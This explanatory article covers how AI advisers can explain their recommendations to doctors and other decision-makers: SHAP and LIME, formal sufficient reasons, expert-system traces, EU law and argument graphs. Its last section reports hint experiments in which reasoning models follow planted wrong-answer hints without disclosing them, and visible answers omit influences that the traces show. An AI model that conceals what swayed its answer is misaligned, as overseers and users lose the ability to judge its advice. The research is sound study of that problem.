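# Explaining AI advice to human decision-makers: summaries of inference, displays of consequences and simulated decisions

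## What an AI adviser is and what its explanations are for

An AI adviser is an AI system that makes recommendations or predictions while a person makes the final decision. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse. In each case, the system turns the recorded facts into a recommendation or a risk score, and then a loan officer, judge or doctor makes the decision and is responsible for the result. An explanation here is any further information about the advice that helps this person decide what to do with it.

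The person needs that help because someone who accepts every recommendation adds nothing and lets every error through, while someone who works out every case from scratch gets no benefit from the system. The person also often knows things that the system does not, such as that a patient lives alone or that a laboratory mishandled a blood sample. To combine such knowledge with the advice, they have to know something about how the system reached its recommendation.

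Decision-makers may want to know different things about an AI system's advice. They may ask why the system gave it, which a summary of the system's reasoning addresses. They may ask what is likely to happen if they follow the advice, which calls for a consequence explanation, a description of what the system predicts will follow from each available option. Or they may ask how the system would decide in other cases, and the natural reply is to run it on other patients or applicants and show what it decides.

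### An invented hospital example

Suppose an emergency department has an adviser that recommends whether to admit a patient. It recommends admission if the patient has low blood pressure and raised lactate, or if the patient is 65 or over and has heart disease. (Lactate is a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.) Written as a formula:

admit = (low blood pressure AND raised lactate) OR (age 65 or over AND heart disease)

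The example is invented, and the rule is not medical guidance. It is useful because anyone can check an explanation against the rule by hand, which nobody can do with a neural network of many millions of parameters. Each of the four facts can be present or absent, so there are sixteen possible patients, and the adviser recommends admission for seven of them.

All four facts are true of the patient who has just arrived. The adviser recommends admission, and either pair of facts alone would have been enough for that recommendation.

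A summary of the reasoning would give the doctor one or both of those pairs. A consequence explanation would predict how this patient is likely to fare on a ward and at home. The rule maps facts to a recommendation and contains no information about what happens afterwards, so the hospital would need a second model to predict outcomes. To show how the adviser decides in other cases, the hospital could run it on altered patients. If the same patient had a normal lactate reading, the adviser would still recommend admission. It would not recommend admission for a 50-year-old with low blood pressure and heart disease but normal lactate. With enough well-chosen cases, the doctor could begin to work out the adviser's policy, which is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation.

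Someone can easily have one kind of knowledge without the others. A doctor can know exactly which facts triggered the advice without knowing whether a night on the ward will help the patient. A manager deciding whether to buy the adviser cares less about this patient than about how the system will handle the next thousand.

### What feature-importance scores leave out

Many existing tools instead show feature-importance scores, one number for each input, meant to convey how much that input contributed to the output. The two dominant methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the system's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the scores. SHAP uses a method from game theory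 for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a reference case, adds the facts of the real case one at a time, notes how much each addition changes the output, and averages each fact's effect over every possible order. These averages are the scores, and they sum to the difference between the outputs for the real case and the reference case.

Suppose SHAP compares the invented patient with someone who has none of the four facts, counting a recommendation to admit as 1 and its absence as 0. The two pairs play the same role in the rule, as do the two facts within each pair, so SHAP gives every fact a score of exactly 0.25. But it would give the same four scores if the adviser recommended admitting anyone with at least one of these facts, or only patients with all four, so the doctor cannot tell from the scores which combination mattered. Suppose the doctor then learns that the blood sample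 stood too long before testing, which can falsely raise the lactate reading. The adviser would still recommend admission, because age and heart disease are enough, but a score of 0.25 suggests that the case for admission has lost a quarter of its strength.

Weights are no better as a guide to what the adviser would recommend for other patients. Suppose each fact carried a weight and the adviser recommended admission whenever a patient's total reached some threshold *t*. Low blood pressure and raised lactate together would have to reach *t*, and so would age and heart disease, so the four weights would add up to at least 2*t*. But low blood pressure and age together must fall short of *t*, and so must raised lactate and heart disease, so the same four weights would add up to less than 2*t*. No list of weights can satisfy both conditions, so none can reproduce even this short rule. The scores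 also contain no information about what will happen to the patient after admission.

Scores are still useful. If the patient's insurer had a score well above zero, the hospital would have good reason to ask why the adviser was using that information.

### Faithfulness, trust and reliance

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the system's output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the adviser gave this explanation: "The patient has low blood pressure and heart disease, a dangerous combination." A cardiologist might find it plausible, but it is unfaithful because the rule never combines those two facts. A doctor who believed it would wrongly expect the adviser to admit the 50-year-old described above.

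Suppose instead that the hospital had trained its adviser on old records, and the system had learned to recommend admission for anyone who arrived at night. A faithful explanation would cite the hour of arrival. The doctor would find that reason absurd, and so would notice a fault that a more plausible explanation would hide. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the system even when the system's advice is wrong for the patient.

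Trust, which is an attitude toward the system, also differs from reliance, which is acting on its advice. A tired doctor may follow the advice of a system she doesn't trust, and another may praise the system in a survey but overrule it every day. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by looking at decisions.

The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People can err by following wrong advice, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting good advice. Counting how often people agree with the system cannot measure calibration, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an adviser is right about 80 patients in 100, and the only choice is to admit a patient or send them home, so overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer. One doctor follows all 80 correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong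 ones. A second follows 70 of the correct ones and all 20 wrong ones. Both follow the advice 90 times, but the first makes the right decision for 90 patients and the second for 70, which is worse than the adviser would have done alone.

An explanation is worth including if it makes people act more like the first doctor. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, since an explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive.

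### The idea in AI safety research

Programs that explain their own advice go back to the expert systems of the 1970s. AI safety researchers took up explanation because they wanted people to be able to supervise advanced systems whose workings they could not follow. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), an early survey of that work, was written by Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute as material for a conference. It places explanation under monitoring, which is meant to help people understand what a system is doing, why, and what alternatives it has considered. Its techniques for making systems transparent include listing the most likely next actions, summarising possible future states and generating narrative explanations of decisions. These correspond closely to showing how a system would act, showing consequences and summarising reasoning, and Mallah suggested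 that one could use them together.

The survey also covers feature-importance scores and local linear approximations like those LIME produces. It treats them as a way to get a coarse understanding of systems whose individual decisions nobody can inspect directly. For deeper explanations, it describes the more ambitious idea of training a system to accompany each answer with a report that helps the operator evaluate it.

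Mallah wanted such a report to leave operators "adequately informed but not overwhelmed", and suggested that a possible minimum was the major factors behind a decision, plus what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For the invented patient, that would fit in two or three lines. A real system draws on far more data and makes many intermediate calculations, and according to the Future of Life Institute survey, the right level of detail is likely to vary with the application. The survey suggests that a system could report more when a situation is risky or uncertain, and that a dialogue would help because people could ask for more detail where they needed it. It also raises two difficulties that remain unresolved. Making a system easier to interpret may reduce its accuracy, and someone may learn to game whatever produces the explanations. The survey is a catalogue of research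 topics and reports no experiments of its own on whether these techniques help the people who use them.

### What European law requires

European law has since turned part of this into duties, some for the benefit of the person who decides and some for the person affected by the decision. Most of them are in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI (cited here from the European Commission's online text), and apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them, here the hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers.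 Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related right under data protection law in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The company could not meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula, but it might do so by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result.

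None of these provisions prescribes a technique, and it is uncertain how much they will achieve. The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does too little about overreliance caused by a system's design and the context in which people use it. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under Article 86 must enable people to challenge the decision.

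As of December 2026, the duties most relevant to a doctor using an adviser do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) that medical devices fall under the 2028 date. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so an admission adviser might qualify under either annex. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

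It is unclear whether a patient could enforce the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the Union's postponement of some rules does not cover Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems in Annex III, and the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. The data protection right in Case C-203/22 applies now, but it concerns automated decisions and may not help a patient whose doctor actually made the decision.

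## Summarising inference as rules, minimal reasons and arguments

The most direct way to summarise a system's reasoning is to show the rules it applied. The expert systems of the 1970s could do this because they reasoned with explicit rules, which their builders had collected from specialists.

### Rule traces in expert systems

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose antibiotics. One of its rules was that a spherical organism that was gram-negative in a standard staining test was probably *Neisseria*. Each conclusion had a certainty factor, 0.8 in this case, which measured how strongly the premises supported it.

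MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked up the rules that could settle the goal and checked their premises. If it was still unclear whether a premise was true, finding out became a new goal, and MYCIN tried further rules or asked the doctor. It recorded every goal and rule in a "history tree", along with why any rule had failed.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which a doctor moves around this tree. When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor typed WHY. The program displayed the goal directly above the question, which was to find the organism's category, and the rule that connected them. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, these findings would be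 strong evidence for the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria, if the patient had caught the infection outside hospital. A second WHY moved up one level, to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW moved down the tree. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the organism's use of oxygen, it displayed another rule. For the gram stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question.

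MYCIN used templates to translate its rules into English. Programmers wrote the rules with a library of 60 basic functions, each of which had a sentence with blanks to fill in, so the program could translate a new rule without anyone writing an explanation for it. The explanations were largely faithful because they drew on the same rules and records as the advice. But the explanation routines did not read the code that ran the rules. Programmers had built their own knowledge of that code into the routines, so anyone who changed the code would have to remember to update the routines too.

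Even a faithful trace could omit the reasons for a rule. Clancey found this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule contained neither fact, so MYCIN could not display them. A doctor treating a child with a life-threatening infection and few other options would want to know these facts, because the treatment might be worth the risk of stained teeth.

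Traces could also mislead. Some rules required a patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic, but the age condition was there only to stop MYCIN asking about alcoholism in children. A student could easily mistake that condition for medical evidence. MYCIN also tried the rules for each goal in the order in which people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for the order of its questions.

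Clancey wanted the system to store justifications separately from the rules and to connect each rule to something the reader already understood. A demonstration program did this for 40 meningitis rules by restating their conditions as steps in the course of an infection. Rewriting every rule as a chain of causes would have been a poor solution. Clancey pointed out that such chains can continue down to chemical bonding, and that doctors often cannot observe the intermediate steps. Experts skip those steps when they diagnose, and many struggled to justify rules they followed every day.

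*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a way to record the justifications for a system while creating it. The test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. When the original program asked for a patient's calcium level and the doctor typed "why?", it gave the accurate but almost uninformative reply that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy.

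XPLAIN generated the advisory program from a model of medical facts and a set of general principles. One principle was that the program should check for any finding that makes a drug's dangerous effects worse, and reduce the dose if it is present. For digitalis, XPLAIN found two matches in the medical facts, low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a dosing step for each. Because XPLAIN kept a record of this derivation, the new program could answer "why?" by explaining that low potassium and digitalis can both contribute to a dangerous heart rhythm. But someone has to write down the facts and principles first, and a mistake in them would produce a wrong dose with a coherent justification.

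People seem to find justifications more convincing than traces. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system, which gave them traces of its reasoning, justifications for that reasoning, and descriptions of its overall strategy. Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. But Ye and Johnson reported acceptance, which is not evidence of whether the auditors made better decisions.

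### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Many current AI advisers contain no rules to display. A neural network computes its output using a huge number of parameters, few of which correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. We can still treat the network as a function from facts to outputs and ask which facts about a case were enough to guarantee the output.

Let *f* be that function and *x* the case in question. A set of facts *S* is sufficient if:

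*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every case *z* that agrees with *x* on all the facts in *S*

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set from which one cannot remove any fact without losing the guarantee. Similarly, changing the facts in a set *C* can change the output if:

*f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for some case *z* that agrees with *x* on all the facts outside *C*

A contrastive reason is a set of this kind that contains no smaller such set. Much of the technical literature, including *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), uses the term "abductive explanation" for a sufficient reason.

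The invented hospital patient has all four facts in the admission rule, and either pair guarantees admission. No single fact does, so the sufficient reasons are {low blood pressure, raised lactate} and {age, heart disease}. Reversing the recommendation means breaking both pairs, so each contrastive reason takes one fact from each pair:

- {low blood pressure, age}
- {low blood pressure, heart disease}
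- {raised lactate, age}
- {raised lactate, heart disease}

Unlike SHAP's scores, these reasons show the doctor that the recommendation does not depend on the blood sample that stood too long, because {age, heart disease} does not include lactate. However, a doctor who saw only the first sufficient reason might think the recommendation no longer had a basis. An interface that saves space by showing only one reason can therefore mislead people even when that reason is correct. A sufficient reason also determines what the adviser will recommend for every other patient who shares those facts.

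A minimal reason is not necessarily the shortest one. If chest pain alone were also enough for admission under the rule, {chest pain} would be a sufficient reason for a patient with all five facts, but {low blood pressure, raised lactate} would still be another.

The two kinds of reason determine each other. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one fact with every sufficient reason, and that the same holds with the two kinds swapped. This property is called hitting-set duality. To see why it holds, suppose we may change only the facts in *C*. If the other facts contain a complete sufficient reason, the output cannot change. So the output can change only if every sufficient reason has at least one fact in *C*.

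For the hospital patient, {low blood pressure, age} contains one fact from each sufficient reason, so changing both facts reverses the recommendation. Changing only blood pressure and lactate cannot reverse it, because {low blood pressure, raised lactate} shares no fact with {age, heart disease}. Conversely, a sufficient reason must share a fact with every contrastive reason, and {low blood pressure, raised lactate} does so with all four.

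Software can use the duality to compute one list from the other. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the duality also implies that a fact appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive reason. A hospital that suspects its AI adviser of basing its advice on patients' insurers therefore needs to check only one list for each patient.

Both definitions cover every combination of facts, including those that no real patient could have. A reason may therefore contain a fact that serves only to exclude impossible patients. Designers can avoid this by adding constraints on which cases count, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists as an advantage of solver-based methods.

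### Computing a sufficient reason

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard algorithm, which starts with all the facts and tests them one at a time. For each fact, a solver checks whether any case that matches the other remaining facts would get a different output. If none would, the algorithm drops the fact; otherwise it keeps it.

Suppose the algorithm tries dropping the hospital patient's facts in the order blood pressure, lactate, age, heart disease. It can drop blood pressure and then lactate, because age and heart disease still guarantee admission. It cannot drop age, because someone with heart disease alone would go home, and it cannot drop heart disease either, so the result is {age, heart disease}. In the opposite order, it would find {low blood pressure, raised lactate}, so a programmer's arbitrary choice of order may decide which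 reason the doctor sees. One pass is enough because dropping further facts only increases the number of cases that match those remaining, so a fact that the algorithm had to keep earlier is still necessary.

With *n* facts, the algorithm calls the solver *n* times, and the difficulty of each check depends on the model. Researchers have done these checks for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, by translating the trees and the vote into a logical formula. For a neural network, even one check is NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Finding the sufficient reason with the fewest facts is harder still, because the software has to search through sets of facts and, for each set, through all the cases that match it.

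Bassan and colleagues made the questions manageable by letting the other facts vary only slightly from their original values. They worked with images, where each fact is the value of a pixel. Their guarantee covers small changes to the other pixels but not arbitrary ones. In the hospital, a similar guarantee would cover the recommendation if the other readings drifted by a few per cent, but not if they had been normal.

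Their own method first merges neurons that behave alike, producing a smaller network whose range of outputs is certain to include the original's. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too crude to show whether a set is sufficient, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for images of handwritten digits, and from about six and a half hours to just under three for traffic signs. Anchors, a popular method based on random sampling, took about a second or less, but in each of the three collections tested, the sets it returned were sufficient for at most a quarter of the images.

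Testing facts one by one accounts for part of the computing time, but facts that pass separate tests cannot always be dropped together. The hospital recommendation survives any change to blood pressure or age alone, but not every change to both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates an upper limit on how much a whole group of pixels could shift the output together, and drops the group if even that shift would not change the answer. For one traffic-sign network, this produced sets averaging 322 facts in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 facts in 185 seconds for VERIX+, the leading earlier method. Because the limit can overestimate the shift, the sets can include pixels that an exact solver would drop. The paper also presents the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network.

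These networks are still small. As of November 2026, the tools that answer the solver's questions do not scale to state-of-the-art models, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). One alternative is to choose an adviser that is easier to explain, such as a neural additive model, which passes each fact through its own small network and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents a method in which each question concerns one of these small networks and the number of questions grows only logarithmically. Such a model cannot reproduce the hospital rule, for the same reason that no list of weights can, but a model that also has networks for pairs of facts can. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* shows that for models with these added networks, the number of questions falls from exponential to linear if the interactions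 have a suitable structure.

Even a fast method may return a reason that is too long to use. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) cite psychological research suggesting that more than nine facts are probably too many for a person. They study a relaxed definition of a reason, which only requires the output to stay the same with high probability δ when the other facts vary at random.

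The reasons can become much shorter. In one of their examples, a model adds up weights for 1,000 facts and answers yes if the total reaches 1,250. The first fact has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1 each. If all the facts are present, an exact sufficient reason needs 251 of them, the first plus any 250 others. But if each of the others were present with a probability of one half, they would add about 500 on average, so the first fact alone would give a yes with a probability of at least 0.999999.

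That figure depends on treating the other facts as independent coin flips. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also defines probabilistic reasons for other distributions, and the choice of distribution can matter a great deal. Suppose nearly all the hospital's patients with low blood pressure also had raised lactate. Low blood pressure alone might then be sufficient with 95% probability. This would be a useful summary for typical patients, but it could fail for someone with low blood pressure and normal lactate, who may be the kind of patient a doctor wants help with.

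Shorter reasons are also not always easier to find. For decision trees, there are efficient methods for finding exact sufficient reasons, but none for finding minimal probabilistic ones unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient method for linear models, which add up weighted facts as in the example above. The method allows a small tolerance in δ, estimates probabilities from random samples, and adds facts in order of how much they support the output.

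### Reports built from recorded inference steps

Sufficient reasons connect inputs to outputs but omit the steps in between. Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) instead return to explicit rules in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* and record the steps that lead to each conclusion. Their engine works on the output of an existing program that scores how well a patient's findings match dengue, malaria and influenza. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes that program and evaluates its scoring, but does not test logical inference or written reports.

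The engine first turns the scores and patient data into facts sorted by type, such as a patient's measurements, how important a finding is for a disease, and whether a measurement was taken. Rules combine these facts into conclusions, and each step records its premises, the rule's identifier, the conclusion and a reason or source. To recommend a test, the engine must establish that critical evidence is missing and find the test listed for that disease in a clinician-reviewed policy. For example, one patient had a white-cell result that did not point to dengue and no result for NS1, a dengue antigen. The engine may recommend an NS1 test for this patient, but it may not treat the white-cell result as missing.

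A fixed procedure writes the report from this record, and every recommendation has to match an entry in the policy. No restriction this tight applies to a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. Das and colleagues suggest that a language model could later write the reports using only content that the record supports, but they have not tested whether it would stay within that content.

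They tested what happens if the engine treats incomplete evidence as missing. They compared 90 pairs of records covering 30 patients and three diseases. The change altered the recommended actions in 20 pairs and removed ten recommendations for urgent review. In those ten, the data included a partly recorded sign of blood thickening, which is a warning sign in dengue. When the engine treated this sign as missing, it recommended rest and oral fluids instead of urgent review.

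Das and colleagues also checked 33,867 patient-disease records, three for each of 11,289 patients. All the records contained the required facts and reports, and all 203,202 numerical comparisons with the original program's output matched. The engine's labels for whether evidence was available were consistent in 99.29% of cases, and the disagreements all followed five recurring patterns. In a separate test, a checking program detected all 450 errors that the researchers had inserted, such as invented rule identifiers.

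These results show that someone can audit the engine's records, but they don't show that its medical conclusions are correct. The engine can faithfully apply a rule that is wrong, and it could fail to recommend a test that the data wrongly marked as done. The records are also incomplete, since some steps keep at most eight findings, and the "proofs" in the title are not proofs that a logician could check independently.

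### Argument graphs

If the doctor disagrees with a premise in such a record, an argument graph can include the objection. Its nodes are claims or arguments, and its links show which ones support or attack others. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard theory of attacks in 1995, and later versions added support. On a cautious reading of the theory, one first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then rejects every argument that the accepted ones attack. One then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

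In the hospital example, two arguments would support the claim that the patient needs admission. One cites low blood pressure and raised lactate, and the other cites age and heart disease. The doctor objects that the blood sample stood too long, so the lactate reading is unreliable. This defeats the first argument, but the second still supports admission. If the doctor then finds that the heart disease entry belongs to another patient, the second argument fails too, and the claim has no support left. If a fresh sample also shows raised lactate, that defeats the objection, so the first argument holds again and so does the recommendation.

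A graph like this suits the consumer group BEUC's demand that explanations enable people to challenge decisions, but only if the system derives its recommendation from the graph. If a designer builds the graph afterwards to fit a neural network's output, a doctor can defeat every argument in it without changing the recommendation. Designers also have to decide what happens when arguments attack each other. For example, if two medical guidelines recommend incompatible treatments, the cautious procedure accepts neither, so someone has to specify which guideline takes priority.

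It is hard to find direct evidence that formal reasons or argument graphs improve people's decisions. Bassan and colleagues and Boumazouza and colleagues judged their explanations mainly by size and computing time, and Das and colleagues did not study clinicians' decisions. A suitable experiment would give some doctors the recommendation with both sufficient reasons or a graph they could contest, and give others the recommendation alone. It would then introduce errors like the spoiled blood sample and count how often each group made the right decision.

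## Reasoning traces and summaries from language models

A language model can explain its advice by writing out a reason in ordinary English, without a solver or an argument graph. But fluent text can look like a record of how the model reached its advice without being one. Researchers have tested whether such explanations help people spot wrong answers.

### What models write and what users see

Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning traces before they answer. A summary is a shorter version of the trace, often written by a second model. An after-the-fact explanation is a justification that a model writes for an existing answer. That model may not have seen the trace, and it may not be the model that gave the answer.

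Suppose the hospital replaced its admission rule with a language model. For the patient with all four facts, the trace might start with blood pressure and lactate, raise a doubt about whether the blood sample was reliable, and then recommend admission because of age and heart disease. A summary might keep the conclusion and omit the doubt about the sample. If the doctor then asked why the patient needed a bed, the model might write a confident and plausible paragraph about lactate, even though the trace based the recommendation on age and heart disease.

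As of May 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed users what appeared to be summaries of reasoning traces instead of the full traces, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), shows its full trace. Users can also ask any chatbot to explain its answer afterwards.

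### Planting hints to test a trace

Even a full trace can leave out something that affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) writes the process in two steps. A model *M* receives an input *x* and generates a trace *c*, then generates an answer *ŷ* from both:

*c* ~ *M*(· | *x*)

*ŷ* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *c*)

Because *x* also appears in the second line, a detail in the input can influence the answer directly without appearing in the trace. Suppose the patient brought a letter from a family doctor recommending admission. The model might recommend admission because of the letter, while its trace included only blood pressure and lactate. A hospital doctor who had also read the letter would mistake the model's advice for an independent second opinion, although it was partly based on the family doctor's.

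Researchers use hints to test whether a model's reasoning trace omits something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the proportion of these switches in which the trace mentions the hint.

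This kind of test goes back to 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. That year, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion could sway models without appearing in their traces. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut traces short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In January 2025, Chua and Evans reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did, but the rates were still low. Later that year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

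Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, drawn from a general knowledge test and a set of graduate-level science problems. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Others presented the answer as part of the question's metadata, as the one an automated grader would accept, or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. The last kind of hint moved the wrong answer to position A without adding any text. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model, in each trace, treated its answer as depending on the hint.

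By this measure, the traces were faithful in 69.7% of cases overall. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reached 84.9% and Qwen3.5-27B 68.3%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed, so the higher score is not evidence of progress. The rate also depends heavily on the judge. Young's alternative method searched each trace for telltale phrases and consulted three other models only if it found none. For the professor hint, this method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Apparently most traces mentioned the professor, but many did not present the professor's opinion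 as a reason for the answer.

The rates also depended on the kind of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgement in 79.4% of the cases involving unauthorised access, but in only 35.5% of those where the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer. This is a concern for hospitals, where earlier notes and colleagues' opinions are much more common than unauthorised access to answers.

A failed hint test is not conclusive, because the model may have switched to the suggested answer by chance, in which case its trace would be right to omit the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues more generally that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, though its experiments used small models with roughly three to eight billion parameters. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, since a trace that mentions a planted hint may still omit other influences. Another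 test is whether an explanation lets people predict what the model will do in other cases.

Users who see only the answer are in a worse position. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases in which the same models had followed a hint to a wrong answer, and searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
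|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 of these cases. Its trace contained such words in 93% of them, but its visible answer never did. Young suggests that training may be responsible, because rewarding correct final answers puts no direct pressure on a model to keep its trace and answer consistent. The word search is crude, since it included words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a trace can easily use without referring to a hint. Still, the gap is so wide that a doctor who reads only the final recommendation could miss the best clue that something had swayed it. A summary might preserve that clue, but only if the summariser's designers make sure it does.

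### Whether traces and summaries help people reject wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested how these kinds of text affect people's judgement. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and were paid $3 plus $0.25 for every correct judgement.

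Each of the five groups had 25 people. One saw only the answer, and another also saw R1's full trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini and limited to 250 words. For the remaining two groups, DeepSeek V3 wrote after-the-fact explanations without seeing the trace. One of these groups got arguments that the answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and the other got arguments for and against the answer.

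| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All judgements that were right | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

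The first column of figures measures appropriate trust in correct answers, and the second shows what Palod and colleagues call misjudgement. The last column shows their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, only the one-sided argument increased the acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and people who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer. False trust was also highest in the group with no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and summaries, like one-sided arguments, can hinder the detection of wrong answers, but their figures do not support this for traces or summaries.

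The trace mainly led people to accept more correct answers, but it did not help them reject wrong ones, and they still accepted more than half of those. Only the arguments for and against clearly led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more wrong ones. Even this result is tentative, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. With so few, a gap of seven points, such as the one between 54.2% and 46.9%, could easily be due to chance.

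Participants' opinions of the explanations are better evidence that they were persuasive. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the traces, although DeepSeek V3 had written the arguments with no access to R1's reasoning. This illustrates the difference between an explanation's plausibility to readers and its faithfulness to the model's reasoning. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and their judgements were right in 55.8% of cases. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and were right in 66.7% of cases. Some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so these figures are not evidence that a clearer trace would cause more mistakes.

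The trace's effect also seemed to depend on what participants already knew, although these subgroups are even smaller. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 63.6% of the time with the trace. When they said they could not solve the problem, the trace group did best, at 58.9%, compared with 46.7% for the group that saw only the answer.

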